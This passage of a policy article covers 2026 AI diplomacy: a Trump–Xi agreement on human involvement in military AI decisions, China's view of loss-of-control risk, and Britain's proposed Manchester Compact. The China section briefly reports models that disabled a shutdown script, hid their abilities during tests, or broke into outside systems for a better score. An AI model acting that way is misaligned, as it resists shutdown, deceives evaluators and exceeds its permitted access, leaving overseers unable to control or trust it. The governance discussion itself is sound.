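After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent presented a different agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. The two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement reduces the danger that a machine starts a war, but it does not cover a civilian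 laboratory that lets AI design its successors.

Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, Mint reports. In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

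### China's position

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously but distrust American calls to slow down. National Technical Committee 260, a Chinese standards body, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement and that people need to watch whether they can still foresee and control where it is going. The committee describes cases that alignment researchers would recognise, in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke into real outside systems to get a better score.

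But the committee makes promoting innovation and development its first priority. It also warns that other countries' export controls could cut off China's supply of chips and software, a danger that American researchers rarely mention. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ in how they frame and rank them.

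In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania wonders why a government that readily suppresses anything it considers harmful has not slowed AI research. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, and expect standards, security assessments and outside testing to contain the risks. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies. Another possible reason it has not slowed research is that a country trying to catch up gains less from a slowdown than the leader does.

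The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's proposals a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, because Amodei says that pacing should preserve the American lead and that export controls should stay. Chinese officials are open to international rules. In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo wants the United Nations to take the main role, which would give China more say than it would have if American companies and their allies wrote the rules.

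### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to bring the two countries into a wider agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his proposed "Manchester Compact", which has four parts. Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit.

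The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Xi used nearly the same words in Shenzhen, where he called for AI to remain under human control, Global Times reports. He may have meant something different by them. Suppose a laboratory lets an AI system design its successor without human direction but can still switch both systems off. Burnham calls this kind of self-improvement a dangerous tipping point. A Chinese official might consider the laboratory safe if it had passed its security assessment, and the agreement on military decisions would not apply. The compact will settle little unless its signatories say which situations it forbids.

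Independent checks also need staff. The American counterpart of Britain's institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at their summit in November 2027 but admits the world cannot wait until then to act. If the trend METR measured continues, AI models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by then as they can now.
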